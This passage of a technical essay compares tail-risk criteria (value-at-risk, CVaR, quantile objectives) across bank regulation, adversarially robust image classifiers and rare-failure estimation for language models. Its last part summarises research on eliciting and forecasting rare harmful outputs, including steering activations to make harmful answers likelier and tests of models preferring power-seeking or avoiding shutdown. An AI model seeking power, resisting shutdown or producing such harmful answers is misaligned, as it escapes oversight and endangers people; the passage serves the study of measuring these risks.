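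To test CVaR, a supervisor must also compare the sizes of the losses. At α = 0.025 there are about six exceedances a year. Their average has a standard error of about 6% if losses follow a bell curve, but 25% under the t distribution, so even an accurate model can look badly wrong. The Committee therefore kept testing models by counting value-at-risk exceedances after it had proposed CVaR for setting capital. Risk.net's *In-depth introduction* to expected shortfall says this combination "looks odd to some".

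### Scoring forecasts

Another argument for the quantile is that it is elicitable. A measure is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true value. For the mean, squared error is such a rule. For value-at-risk, a forecast q followed by a loss x can receive the penalty

S(q, x) = α(q − x) if x ≤ q, and (1 − α)(x − q) if x > q.

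At α = 0.01, each dollar by which the forecast is too low adds 99 times as much to the penalty as a dollar by which it is too high. As with the uneven steps of the quantile learner in the HIV section, this asymmetry makes the expected penalty lowest when losses exceed the forecast q with probability α. A supervisor can therefore rank banks' models on the same portfolio by their average penalties, and no bank can expect to improve its score by reporting a figure it does not believe.

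Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proved that no such rule exists for CVaR alone. The bond from the earlier example shows why. At α = 0.05 it has a CVaR of 80, and so does a certain loss of 80. Suppose a scoring rule made 80 the best forecast in both cases. Now let a fair coin decide which of the two the bank holds. The expected penalty is the average of the penalties in the two cases, so 80 is still the best forecast. But the bank now loses 100 with probability 2% and 80 with probability 50%, and its CVaR is

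(0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 80) / 0.05 = 88.

The rule would reward the wrong answer.

Gneiting's result is a reason to ask banks for both value-at-risk and CVaR, but only a weak reason to keep value-at-risk as the basis for capital. Fissler and Ziegel (2016) showed that a scoring rule can elicit the two together, so a bank that reports both can receive a valid score. Reporting both also distinguishes the bond from the certain loss, which have the same CVaR but values-at-risk of 0 and 80 respectively. Acerbi and Székely (2014) argue that elicitability matters for comparing models, not for testing whether one model is acceptable. Counting exceedances, for example, does not use a scoring rule.

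Expectiles satisfy both requirements. An expectile is the level q at which the average excess above q, multiplied by a weight τ, equals the average shortfall below q, multiplied by 1 − τ. Delage cites a proof by Bellini and Bignozzi (2015) that expectiles with τ of at least 0.5 are the only measures that are both coherent and elicitable. Mihatsch and Neuneier's cautious learner, which gave bad surprises more weight than good ones, converges to an expectile when applied to a single gamble. With τ = 0.99, the bond has an expectile of 80.5, close to its CVaR. A bank's directors would probably find this number harder to interpret than an average of the worst 5% of cases.

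### How much weight rare losses regain

CVaR avoids the faults that come from ignoring the size of the worst losses. It doesn't make concentrated holdings look safer than diversified ones, and a bank can't hide a large loss by making its probability slightly lower than α. But the result again depends on losses that hardly anyone has observed.

The Basel Committee expected the opposite, saying that CVaR at 97.5% is often less sensitive to extreme outliers than value-at-risk at 99%. This can be true for a moderate outlier. Suppose a bank's losses on the seven worst days of a 250-day year were 10, 8, 5, 4.5, 4, 3.8 and 3.6. Its value-at-risk is the third-worst loss, 5, and its CVaR is the average of the worst 6.25 days, 5.8. If a new day with a loss of 12 replaces an ordinary one, value-at-risk rises by 60%, to 8, and CVaR by 23%, to 7.1. But if the new loss is 50 instead, value-at-risk is still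 8, while CVaR more than doubles, to 13.2.

The effect is much stronger when the largest loss may be missing from the data. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give the example of an uninsured driver with a 7.5% chance of a minor accident costing $2,500 and a 0.5% chance of a major one costing $1 million. At α = 0.05, the value-at-risk is $2,500 and the CVaR is $102,250.

Now suppose an analyst knows the cost of each kind of accident but has to estimate the probabilities from the records of 250 such drivers. As long as at least 5% of the drivers had an accident of some kind, the results are:

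| Major accidents in the records | Chance of this number | Estimated value-at-risk | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 1 | 36% | $2,500 | $82,300 |
| 2 | 22% | $2,500 | $162,100 |
| 3 or more | 13% | $2,500 | $241,900 or more |

The value-at-risk estimate is right every time, but it leaves out the accident that would ruin the driver. CVaR includes that accident, but its estimate depends mostly on luck, and in more than a quarter of cases the analyst sees no sign of the danger. CVaR is the better criterion for setting capital when there is independent evidence about extreme losses, such as a past crisis. The search for a stress period is therefore at least as important to the new rules as the switch from value-at-risk to CVaR. When the only evidence is a short and quiet record, CVaR has little advantage, and value-at-risk is easier to check.

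CVaR still gives rare losses much less influence than the worst-case criterion. It multiplies a probability by at most 1/α, so an outcome with a probability p below α has a weight of at most p/α. At α = 0.025, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 million adds about 4 cents to the CVaR. The same chance adds nothing to the value-at-risk, while the worst-case criterion includes the full $1 million. A loss with a probability of one in a million would have to be about 25,000 times as large as the CVaR of the other losses to double the total.

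## Image classifiers: correct under most perturbations or under all

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture as, for example, "cat" or "truck". The uninsured driver in the last section has accidents by chance, but a classifier may also face someone who searches for its mistakes. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call such a change a perturbation, and they call a picture that fools the classifier an adversarial example.

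A worst-case criterion requires a classifier to give an image the right label under every small perturbation. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed requiring the right label under most small perturbations, which applies a quantile criterion to each image.

### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training adjusts a neural network to lower its average loss on labelled pictures, where the loss measures how wrong each answer is. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst losses instead:

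min over classifiers h of E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(h(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is a perturbation and Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. The criterion takes the worst case over the permitted perturbations of each picture, then the expected value over pictures.

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, and a perturbation may change each value by up to 8. There are too many combinations to try them all, so researchers use projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for one that produces a high loss. It repeatedly nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss and brings back any value that has moved too far. They then train the network on the altered pictures.

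The protection reduces accuracy on unaltered ("clean") pictures. In the 2022 experiments, an ordinary network classified 94.38% of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and a network trained against PGD classified 84.38% correctly. On test pictures altered by PGD, the ordinary network scored 1.25% and the PGD-trained network scored 47.07%.

### Ignoring a fraction of the perturbations

Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of this cost. They give the perturbations a probability distribution, usually one that makes all of them equally likely, and ignore the worst fraction ρ, which is the α of earlier sections. In place of the maximum they put the ρ-essential supremum:

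the smallest u such that P( loss(h(x + δ), y) > u ) ≤ α.

This is the value-at-risk of the loss on one picture. At α = 0 it becomes the essential supremum, which ignores only perturbations with a total probability of zero.

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With α = 0.05, the criteria then score a picture as follows:

| Share of perturbations with a wrong label | Average | Quantile | CVaR | Worst case |
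|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 6% | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The quantile is hard to use in training because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the share passes 5% and is flat everywhere else. A small improvement to the network usually leaves it unchanged, so the training program cannot tell which way to adjust the weights. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise CVaR, which is never lower than the quantile and rises steadily with the share of errors up to α. They calculate it with a formula from finance:

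CVaR_α(L) = min over t of [ t + E(max(L − t, 0)) / α ],

where L is the loss under a random perturbation. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws M random perturbations of a picture and computes the loss under each.
2. It raises the threshold t if more than a fraction α of the losses reach it, and lowers t if fewer do.
3. It repeats the first two steps a few times with new perturbations.
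4. It adjusts the network to reduce the average amount by which the losses exceed t.

### Why the relaxation is cheap in high dimensions

Robey and colleagues support the method with a theorem, Proposition 4.1, about a simplified problem. Each picture is a point in d dimensions and belongs to one of two classes. The classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A perturbation moves a picture to any point within distance ε, and all such points are equally likely.

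The best linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, performs as if the centres were closer to the boundary by a distance v. Under the worst-case criterion, v is the full ε. Under the quantile criterion, v is the distance toward the boundary that a random perturbation exceeds with probability α. This distance shrinks as the dimension d grows, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre.

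The theorem concerns the gap between the classifier's robust error and the lowest possible error on clean pictures. As d grows, this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for any fixed α above 0 and up to 0.5, but it does not shrink at α = 0.

Suppose the centres are 2 from the boundary, ε is 1 and the classes are equally common. The lowest possible clean error is 2.3%, and the worst-case error is 15.9% in any number of dimensions. At α = 0.01 the results are:

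| Dimensions | Distance v | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| 3,072 | 0.04 | 2.5% |

Less accuracy is lost because the requirement is easier, and the classifier need not change. When the classes are equally common, the best boundary runs halfway between them under all of these criteria, so the same classifier has a robust error of 2.5% if it must be correct under most perturbations and 15.9% if it must be correct under all. The theorem therefore explains why a classifier can be protected against most perturbations without losing much accuracy, but it does not show that the protected classifier is any safer than an ordinary one.

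### What an attacker does with the ignored fraction

As of 2022, the experiments seemed to confirm that relaxing the criterion had little downside. For each test picture, Robey and colleagues drew 100 random perturbations and counted the picture as a success at α = 0.01 if the network labeled it correctly under at least 99 of them. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures classified correctly.

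| Training method | Clean | Under 99% of perturbations | Under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Relaxed (CVaR) | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The relaxed method loses about half a point of clean accuracy. In the middle column it scores at least five points higher than any other method in the 2022 comparison, but in the last column it scores even lower than ordinary training. The pattern is similar on SVHN, a collection of images of house numbers, where the relaxed method scores 95.00%, 91.74% and 3.11%.

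The values in the last column fall so sharply because an attacker searches for perturbations that cause errors instead of drawing them at random. The cutoff allows the network to get those perturbations wrong as long as they are rare. If one perturbation in a million changes the label, the criterion at α = 0.01 ignores it, but an attacker who finds it succeeds every time.

An attacker can shift a linear classifier's total far more than a random perturbation within the same limits usually does. Suppose the classifier adds up the 3,072 colour values of a picture, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and chooses the label according to whether the total is above a threshold. If each value changes independently by a random amount, uniformly distributed between −8 and 8, most of the changes cancel, and the total shifts with a standard deviation of 256. An attacker who changes every value by 8 in the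 harmful direction shifts the total by 24,576.

| Protection required | Distance needed from the threshold |
|---|---|
| 99% of random perturbations (α = 0.01) | 596 |
| All but one in a billion | 1,535 |
| Every permitted perturbation | 24,576 |

Choosing a smaller α hardly helps. Ignoring one perturbation in a billion instead of one in a hundred increases the required distance by less than a thousand, and an attacker can still shift the total 16 times as far. Neural networks are not linear, but the 2022 results follow the same pattern.

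The objection applies to quantile criteria in general, because α is a probability under some distribution, and an adversary chooses the outcome instead of drawing it from that distribution, as the opponent did in Heger's problem. CVaR corrects the main faults of value-at-risk in bank regulation, but the objection still applies to it. CVaR averages over the worst α fraction of outcomes, so at α = 0.01 it gives a one-in-a-million perturbation a weight of at most one in ten thousand.

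If the perturbations are random, such as electronic noise in a camera, the middle column is the relevant one and the collapse under attack does not matter. Even then, as with the scenario approach to controllers, the 99% applies only to the distribution that the designer assumed.

### A fault in the relaxed objective

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found that a network can satisfy the relaxed objective on a picture while misclassifying the picture itself. Suppose a network labels a clean picture of a dog "cat" but labels 99.5% of its perturbed versions "dog". At α = 0.01, the quantile loss for that picture is 0.

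They correct this by scoring each picture by the larger of its clean loss and its quantile loss. With right-or-wrong scoring, the total is then the clean error rate plus the share of pictures that the network gets right but that lie too close to its decision boundary. The second part behaves like a penalty on the length of the boundary, so training discourages the thin spikes needed to misclassify one picture but not its neighbours.

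The correction also affects a 2022 theoretical claim that the method covers the whole range from ordinary to adversarial training. The CVaR loss in the table above is min(q/α, 1), where q is the share of perturbations with a wrong label. As α grows without limit, this loss goes to 0 for every classifier. It does not become the ordinary clean error at any α, but the corrected version does. As α goes to 0, the lowest achievable loss approaches that of adversarial training under mild conditions. The classifiers that achieve it can still differ from those that adversarial training favors, because a single misclassified point takes up no volume among the random perturbations.

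Bungert and colleagues also ran the 2022 code again on CIFAR-10, with the published settings and three runs for each α. Their results for the original objective are, in per cent:

| α in training | Clean | Under 99% of perturbations | Under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.73 | 69.96 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 88.28 | 78.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 89.97 | 80.87 | 7.20 |
| 0.5 | 90.74 | 81.57 | 1.99 |

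Even the best figure in the middle column is seven points below the published 88.55%, and slightly below the 82.32% that Robey and colleagues reported for PGD training. The network trained to ignore 1% of perturbations also performs worst on the other 99%. The sampling may be responsible, because the program draws only 20 perturbations at a time, and 82% of such draws contain none of the worst 1%. Bungert and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm has difficulty with very small α. These figures also do not show the pattern Robey and colleagues reported, in which a smaller α in training improves accuracy under attack.

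The corrected objective gave similar scores. Pictures like the misclassified dog occurred in practice, but for the vast majority of misclassified pictures, the network also got all 100 perturbed versions wrong. The correction did not clearly reduce the number of pictures like the dog. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to the same rough estimate of CVaR.

### How much data each criterion needs

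A network that handles perturbations of its training pictures may still fail on new ones. Robey and colleagues prove that some learning problems need fewer training examples under the quantile criterion than under the worst-case criterion. For any small α₀, they construct a problem in which the worst-case criterion needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/α₀), while the quantile criterion needs only a constant number for any α between α₀ and 1 − α₀. At α₀ = 0.01 the logarithm is 6.6, so the advantage in this construction is modest unless α₀ is extremely small.

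The advantage is not general either. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) studies proper learners, which must choose their answer from a fixed class of classifiers, as when training a network with a fixed design. In ordinary learning, such a learner succeeds with enough data if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. Under the worst-case criterion, a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees success. Raman and colleagues prove that it doesn't guarantee success under the quantile criterion either, for any α from 0 up to 1, even when the VC dimension is 1.

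Their proof uses the jump at α. Around each of many pictures, every classifier in the class mislabels exactly a fraction α of the perturbations, and the criterion ignores these errors. Each classifier also has tiny extra regions of error around some of the pictures, which push the fraction just above α, so it fails on those pictures. Two classifiers can therefore agree almost everywhere and still succeed on quite different pictures. For any number of training examples, there is a class of this kind in which some classifier is perfect by this criterion, yet with probability at least 1/7 the learner picks one that fails on more than 1/8 of new examples.

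Raman and colleagues give three ways to restore learning from a class with a finite VC dimension:

- The learner can minimise a loss without a jump, such as min(q/α, 1). The amount of data that guarantees success grows roughly as 1/α², so going from α = 0.1 to 0.01 takes at least a hundred times as much.
- The learner can train at a stricter level than the one used to judge it. For example, it could train at α = 0.01, and its errors at α = 0.02 would then be close to the lowest achievable at 0.01. Halving the distance between the two levels roughly quadruples the data.
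- The learner can minimise the worst-case loss on its training examples. With enough data, its error rate under the quantile criterion will be little more than the lowest worst-case error rate in the class, whatever the distribution of the perturbations.

The first result supports training with CVaR, since min(q/α, 1) is the CVaR of the right-or-wrong loss. The third result gives a reason to use adversarial training even when nobody is attacking, because the designer does not have to know how the perturbations are distributed. The third result's guarantee is weak when the lowest worst-case error is high, as on CIFAR-10, where the best methods in the 2022 comparison still failed on about half the images under attack.

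### PRBench and the choice of denominator

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well adversarial training protects against random perturbations. They trained 229 models on seven image datasets and concluded that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for random perturbations. With one common network on CIFAR-10, PGD training scored 98.01% at α = 0.01 and CVaR training scored 92.56%, the reverse of the 2022 ranking.

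Robey and colleagues count successes as a share of all test pictures, while *PRBench* counts them as a share of the pictures that the network classifies correctly before perturbation. The third column of figures is a new calculation, not a PRBench result. It is the PRBench score multiplied by clean accuracy, which gives the share of all pictures that a network gets right both in the original and under at least 99% of perturbations. All figures except the times are percentages.

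| Training method | Clean | α = 0.01, of pictures first classified correctly | α = 0.01, of all pictures | Under a C&W attack | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 89.82 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.17 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 0.02 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 92.56 | 83.2 | 0.0 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 49.18 | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 98.14 | 85.9 | 47.06 | 27 |

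Random-noise training uses one randomly perturbed copy of each picture. KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training, searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, is another way to search for errors.

PGD training leads CVaR training by more than five points on PRBench's measure but trails it by one point when all pictures count. Ordinary training beats both when all pictures count, and random noise, one of the methods that need the least compute, does best. Dividing the 2022 results by clean accuracy converts them to PRBench's measure, if we assume that a picture the network gets wrong never passes the test. PGD training then scores 97.6% and the relaxed method 94.4%, so PGD would also have won in 2022 on PRBench's measure.

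*PRBench* describes the earlier practice as a potential inconsistency in the 2022 code and corrects it. It argues that a network that keeps giving the same wrong label under perturbation is not usefully robust. This is true, but the 2022 test compares each answer with the correct label, so it already counts a picture that stays wrong as a failure. *PRBench* also quotes a paper's statement that the robustness of a misclassified picture should be 0. That is a reason to keep such pictures in the average as zeros, and *PRBench*'s own measure of accuracy under attack does include them.

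Leaving out pictures that a classifier already gets wrong can reward a useless classifier. A program that labels everything "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and no perturbation ever changes its answer, so it scores 100% on PRBench's measure but only 10% when all pictures are counted. The share of all pictures is more relevant for choosing a classifier to label new pictures, but PRBench's measure is still useful for finding out how easily noise could change an answer already known to be right.

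Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the noise is stronger at test time than in training. *PRBench* also reports the average share of perturbations that leave a correct label unchanged. Multiplying this share by clean accuracy gives 93.3% for random-noise training and 83.5% for PGD adversarial training at the noise level used in training. At about four times that level, random-noise training gets 66.4%, CVaR 61.4% and PGD 79.5%. But switching the training noise from uniform to bell-shaped is enough to match PGD at that level, with 79.6%.

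The benchmark also shows why testing with one attack is not enough. The CVaR network classified 33.45% of pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, but none under the C&W attack. CVaR training took twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had presented it as needing considerably less computation. Its robustness did carry over better to new pictures, with a score 3.9 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 11.4 points lower for PGD.

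*PRBench* uses these results to propose a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random perturbations. This is reasonable if an attack is possible, because adversarial training is then necessary anyway and also protects against noise. If only mild noise is expected, training on noise seems better, since it keeps about ten percentage points more clean accuracy than PGD with a tenth of the computation.

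### Giving the worst examples less weight

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) tried to improve protection against noise while still searching for errors. Their program adds random noise at every step of its search for adversarial examples, so it finds a variety of them instead of just the most harmful. It then weights each example in proportion to exp(−β × loss), which reduces the influence of the most extreme ones.

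On CIFAR-10, with the same type of network as in the PRBench table, the results in per cent were:

| Training method | Clean | Correct under noise of scale 0.1 | Correct under noise of scale 0.2 | Under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00 | 95.26 | 77.03 | 45.80 |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44 | 95.53 | 80.62 | 32.53 |

The method gains 3.6 points under strong noise, gains almost nothing under weaker noise, and loses 13 points under attack. The noise scores are higher than clean accuracy, so they must exclude at least some of the pictures that the network gets wrong. If they exclude all of those pictures, the method still improves the score at scale 0.2 when every picture is counted, from 63.2% to 66.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the method raised a larger network's score from 58.99% to 67.12% under the same noise and lowered it from 24.04% to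 17.26% under attack.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* attributes the gains partly to the weights, but most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the noisy search. Without weights, the method already scored 79.81% at scale 0.2. The weights can have little effect when β is 0.001, the paper's sample value, because an example with a loss of 10 then has only 1% less weight than one with a loss of 0.1. Much larger weights would defeat the purpose, because the paper's convergence theorem implies that the full theoretical weights turn the method into training on random noise.

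### Quantiles over places instead of pixels

A quantile criterion is easier to defend when nobody chooses the variation in order to cause errors. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, apply one to domains, which are different sources of data such as hospitals or cameras. Their method measures a classifier's average loss in each training domain, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of these losses, and minimises a chosen quantile of it. (They write α for the share of domains protected, so their 0.90 is an α of 0.10 here.) In one test, they trained a classifier to recognise 182 animal species using images from 243 wildlife cameras, then tested it on images from 48 new cameras. Compared with ordinary training, ignoring the worst 10% of domains lowered the loss at that quantile from 2.73 to 1.81 and the average loss from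 1.31 to 0.98. Ignoring only 1% lowered the loss at the worst new camera from 5.25 to 3.55. However, 1% of 48 cameras is less than one camera, so the test provides little evidence about such a small α. The method also assumes that new domains resemble the training domains, so it gives no guarantee for a classifier trained on forest cameras and used in a desert.

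## Language models in wide use: how rare is rare enough to ignore

Eastwood and colleagues' wildlife classifier was applied to only 48 new cameras. A language model may answer billions of queries, so failures far too rare to appear in a test can still occur in use. The α that a developer can safely ignore therefore depends on how many queries the model will answer.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

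If a model fails with probability p on each query, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts current use at billions of queries a day. The last column of the table assumes two billion a day for a year.

| Failure probability p | 1 million queries | 10 million queries | 1 billion queries | 730 billion queries |
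|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 63% | 99.995% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% | 99.9% |

To keep the chance of at least one failure near 1% over a billion queries, p must be about 10⁻¹¹. Over the year of use in the last column, p must be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

In a footnote, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one failure in n queries by np, where p is the chance that a single query fails. For a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, np is 1, but that is the average number of failures. The chance of at least one failure is 63%, because some sets of a million queries contain several failures and others contain none.

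The same formula converts a quantile criterion from one response to many. A developer who applies α = 0.01 to each response ignores up to ten million bad responses in a billion. If the developer instead applies α = 0.01 to the worst of n responses, the level for each response is 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), or roughly α/n, which is again 10⁻¹¹ for a billion responses.

This strict level makes sense only if a single failure is intolerable. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) argues for finer tests by pointing out that in a million queries, a model with 99.9% accuracy makes about 1,000 errors and one with 99.999% accuracy makes about 10. If the errors are wrong sums, their number is what matters, and expected value already measures that. But even one error may be too many if it could help someone make a weapon.

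The formula also assumes that the developer knows p. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault that makes it fail once in 100,000 queries, and that without the fault it never fails. The average failure probability is one in a million, but the chance of at least one failure is about 10%, whether the model answers a million queries or ten million. As with the factory's identical machines, more use does not average out a mistake about the model. But the chance of at least one failure is never more than np, however the failures are related, so a failure probability of 10⁻¹¹ is always low enough for a billion queries.

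### Why ordinary tests miss these failures

If a model passes N independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. A thousand successful tests therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 10⁻¹¹ would take about 300 billion tests without a failure, equal to 150 days of traffic at two billion queries a day.

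Even very large tests fall far short of this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted each kind of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At two billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 10,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

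Testing each query only once also understates the risk, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The share rose from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

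### Forecasting from the largest values

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences between queries to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a particular behaviour. Two queries may both produce a refusal in a test, although one would produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in a million. If each of n queries gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is

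1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with high values, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those values will be in a larger set:

1. They estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a small sample.
2. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
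4. They extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back to probabilities.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the queries become ten times rarer. A straight line implies that each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast elicitation probability for the most dangerous query in 100,000 is therefore 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60. A developer who applied a quantile criterion with α = 0.01 to the queries would see only the 10⁻⁶ and miss this much higher probability.

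The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies it for many distributions but not all. The line also implies that the highest elicitation probability approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. In the example, the forecast for the most dangerous query in a billion is 45%. If a safeguard capped every query's success rate at 5%, the method would not detect that cap from a small sample.

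To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 other queries, or up to 500,000 draws for the total risk. For most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which a model can compute without generating many responses. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast was wrong, calculated from the average error in the logarithm.

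| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest | Bell curve through all |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 19 | 330 |

A typical error factor of 47 is large, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. The others must have been wrong by a factor in the thousands or more. The average absolute error was still below 0.02 because many of the probabilities were so small. An error that small is reassuring for a single query, but over a billion queries the difference between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ matters a great deal. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it erred on the cautious side more often.

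The forecasts were better in a smaller test that counted any response containing a relevant keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for using the highest value in the sample. Jones and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with up to 100,000 instructions to the model. They forecast the share of instructions that would make the model prefer the bad action, typically to within a factor of 11.

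These tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, since it only means extending the line somewhat further on a logarithmic plot, but nobody could check the result by brute force. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so an unusual sample can change its slope considerably.

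### Estimating a rare output directly

An earlier approach estimates the small probability itself. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random input would make a transformer choose a particular next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their models had one, two or four layers and were far smaller than commercial models. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but limited each estimation method to 65,536.

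Their most successful methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution in which the failure is common and then corrects for the change. Suppose 20 of 1,000 such inputs produce the failure, and each of the 20 is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original. The estimated probability of failure under the original distribution is 0.02 / 10,000, or two in a million.

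Importance sampling has to find some inputs that cause the failure, but Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't. It splits the model's internal activations for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling in their tests, but it could be useful when failures are very hard to find. For example, if a cryptographic function scrambled a model's output, no search would find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate.

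The artificial combinations are reliable only if the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this method tends to overestimate rare events, while importance sampling often finds no failures and returns zero. Which error is worse depends on the use. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule penalizes an estimate ten times too low almost five times as much as one ten times too high, and gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu's own method often did better when both errors counted about equally, but the artificial-combination method could do better when underestimates were penalized heavily.

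Their method, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. A tester might start with 1,000 random cases, keep the 100 closest to failure, and make variations of those until there are again 1,000 cases at least that close. Each round reduces the probability of getting such a case at random by a factor of ten. If 300 of the 1,000 cases are failures after five rounds, the estimated probability of failure is 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in a million.

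Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to models whose internals are not available, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimate how often these models produce extremely long responses. To get a precise probability, they generate artificial prompts from random numbers, and their estimates vary a lot with how the prompts are generated. They present the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as forecasts of real use.

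Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling, but they change the model instead of the query. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful responses more likely, then weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, for which the same number of ordinary samples would usually give an estimate of zero. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and directs more of the sampling to promising partial responses as the model writes them.

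These methods produce examples of the failure as well as an estimate of its probability. For instance, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found that completions with extreme readability scores were highly repetitive, a pattern that a filter could check for.

### Choosing a prompt by a quantile

For more common failures, a developer can get a guarantee without assuming a straight line or any other shape for the distribution. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) start with a sample of independent losses, such as the toxicity of each response. They sort the losses and use the fact that the ranks behave the same way whatever the distribution.

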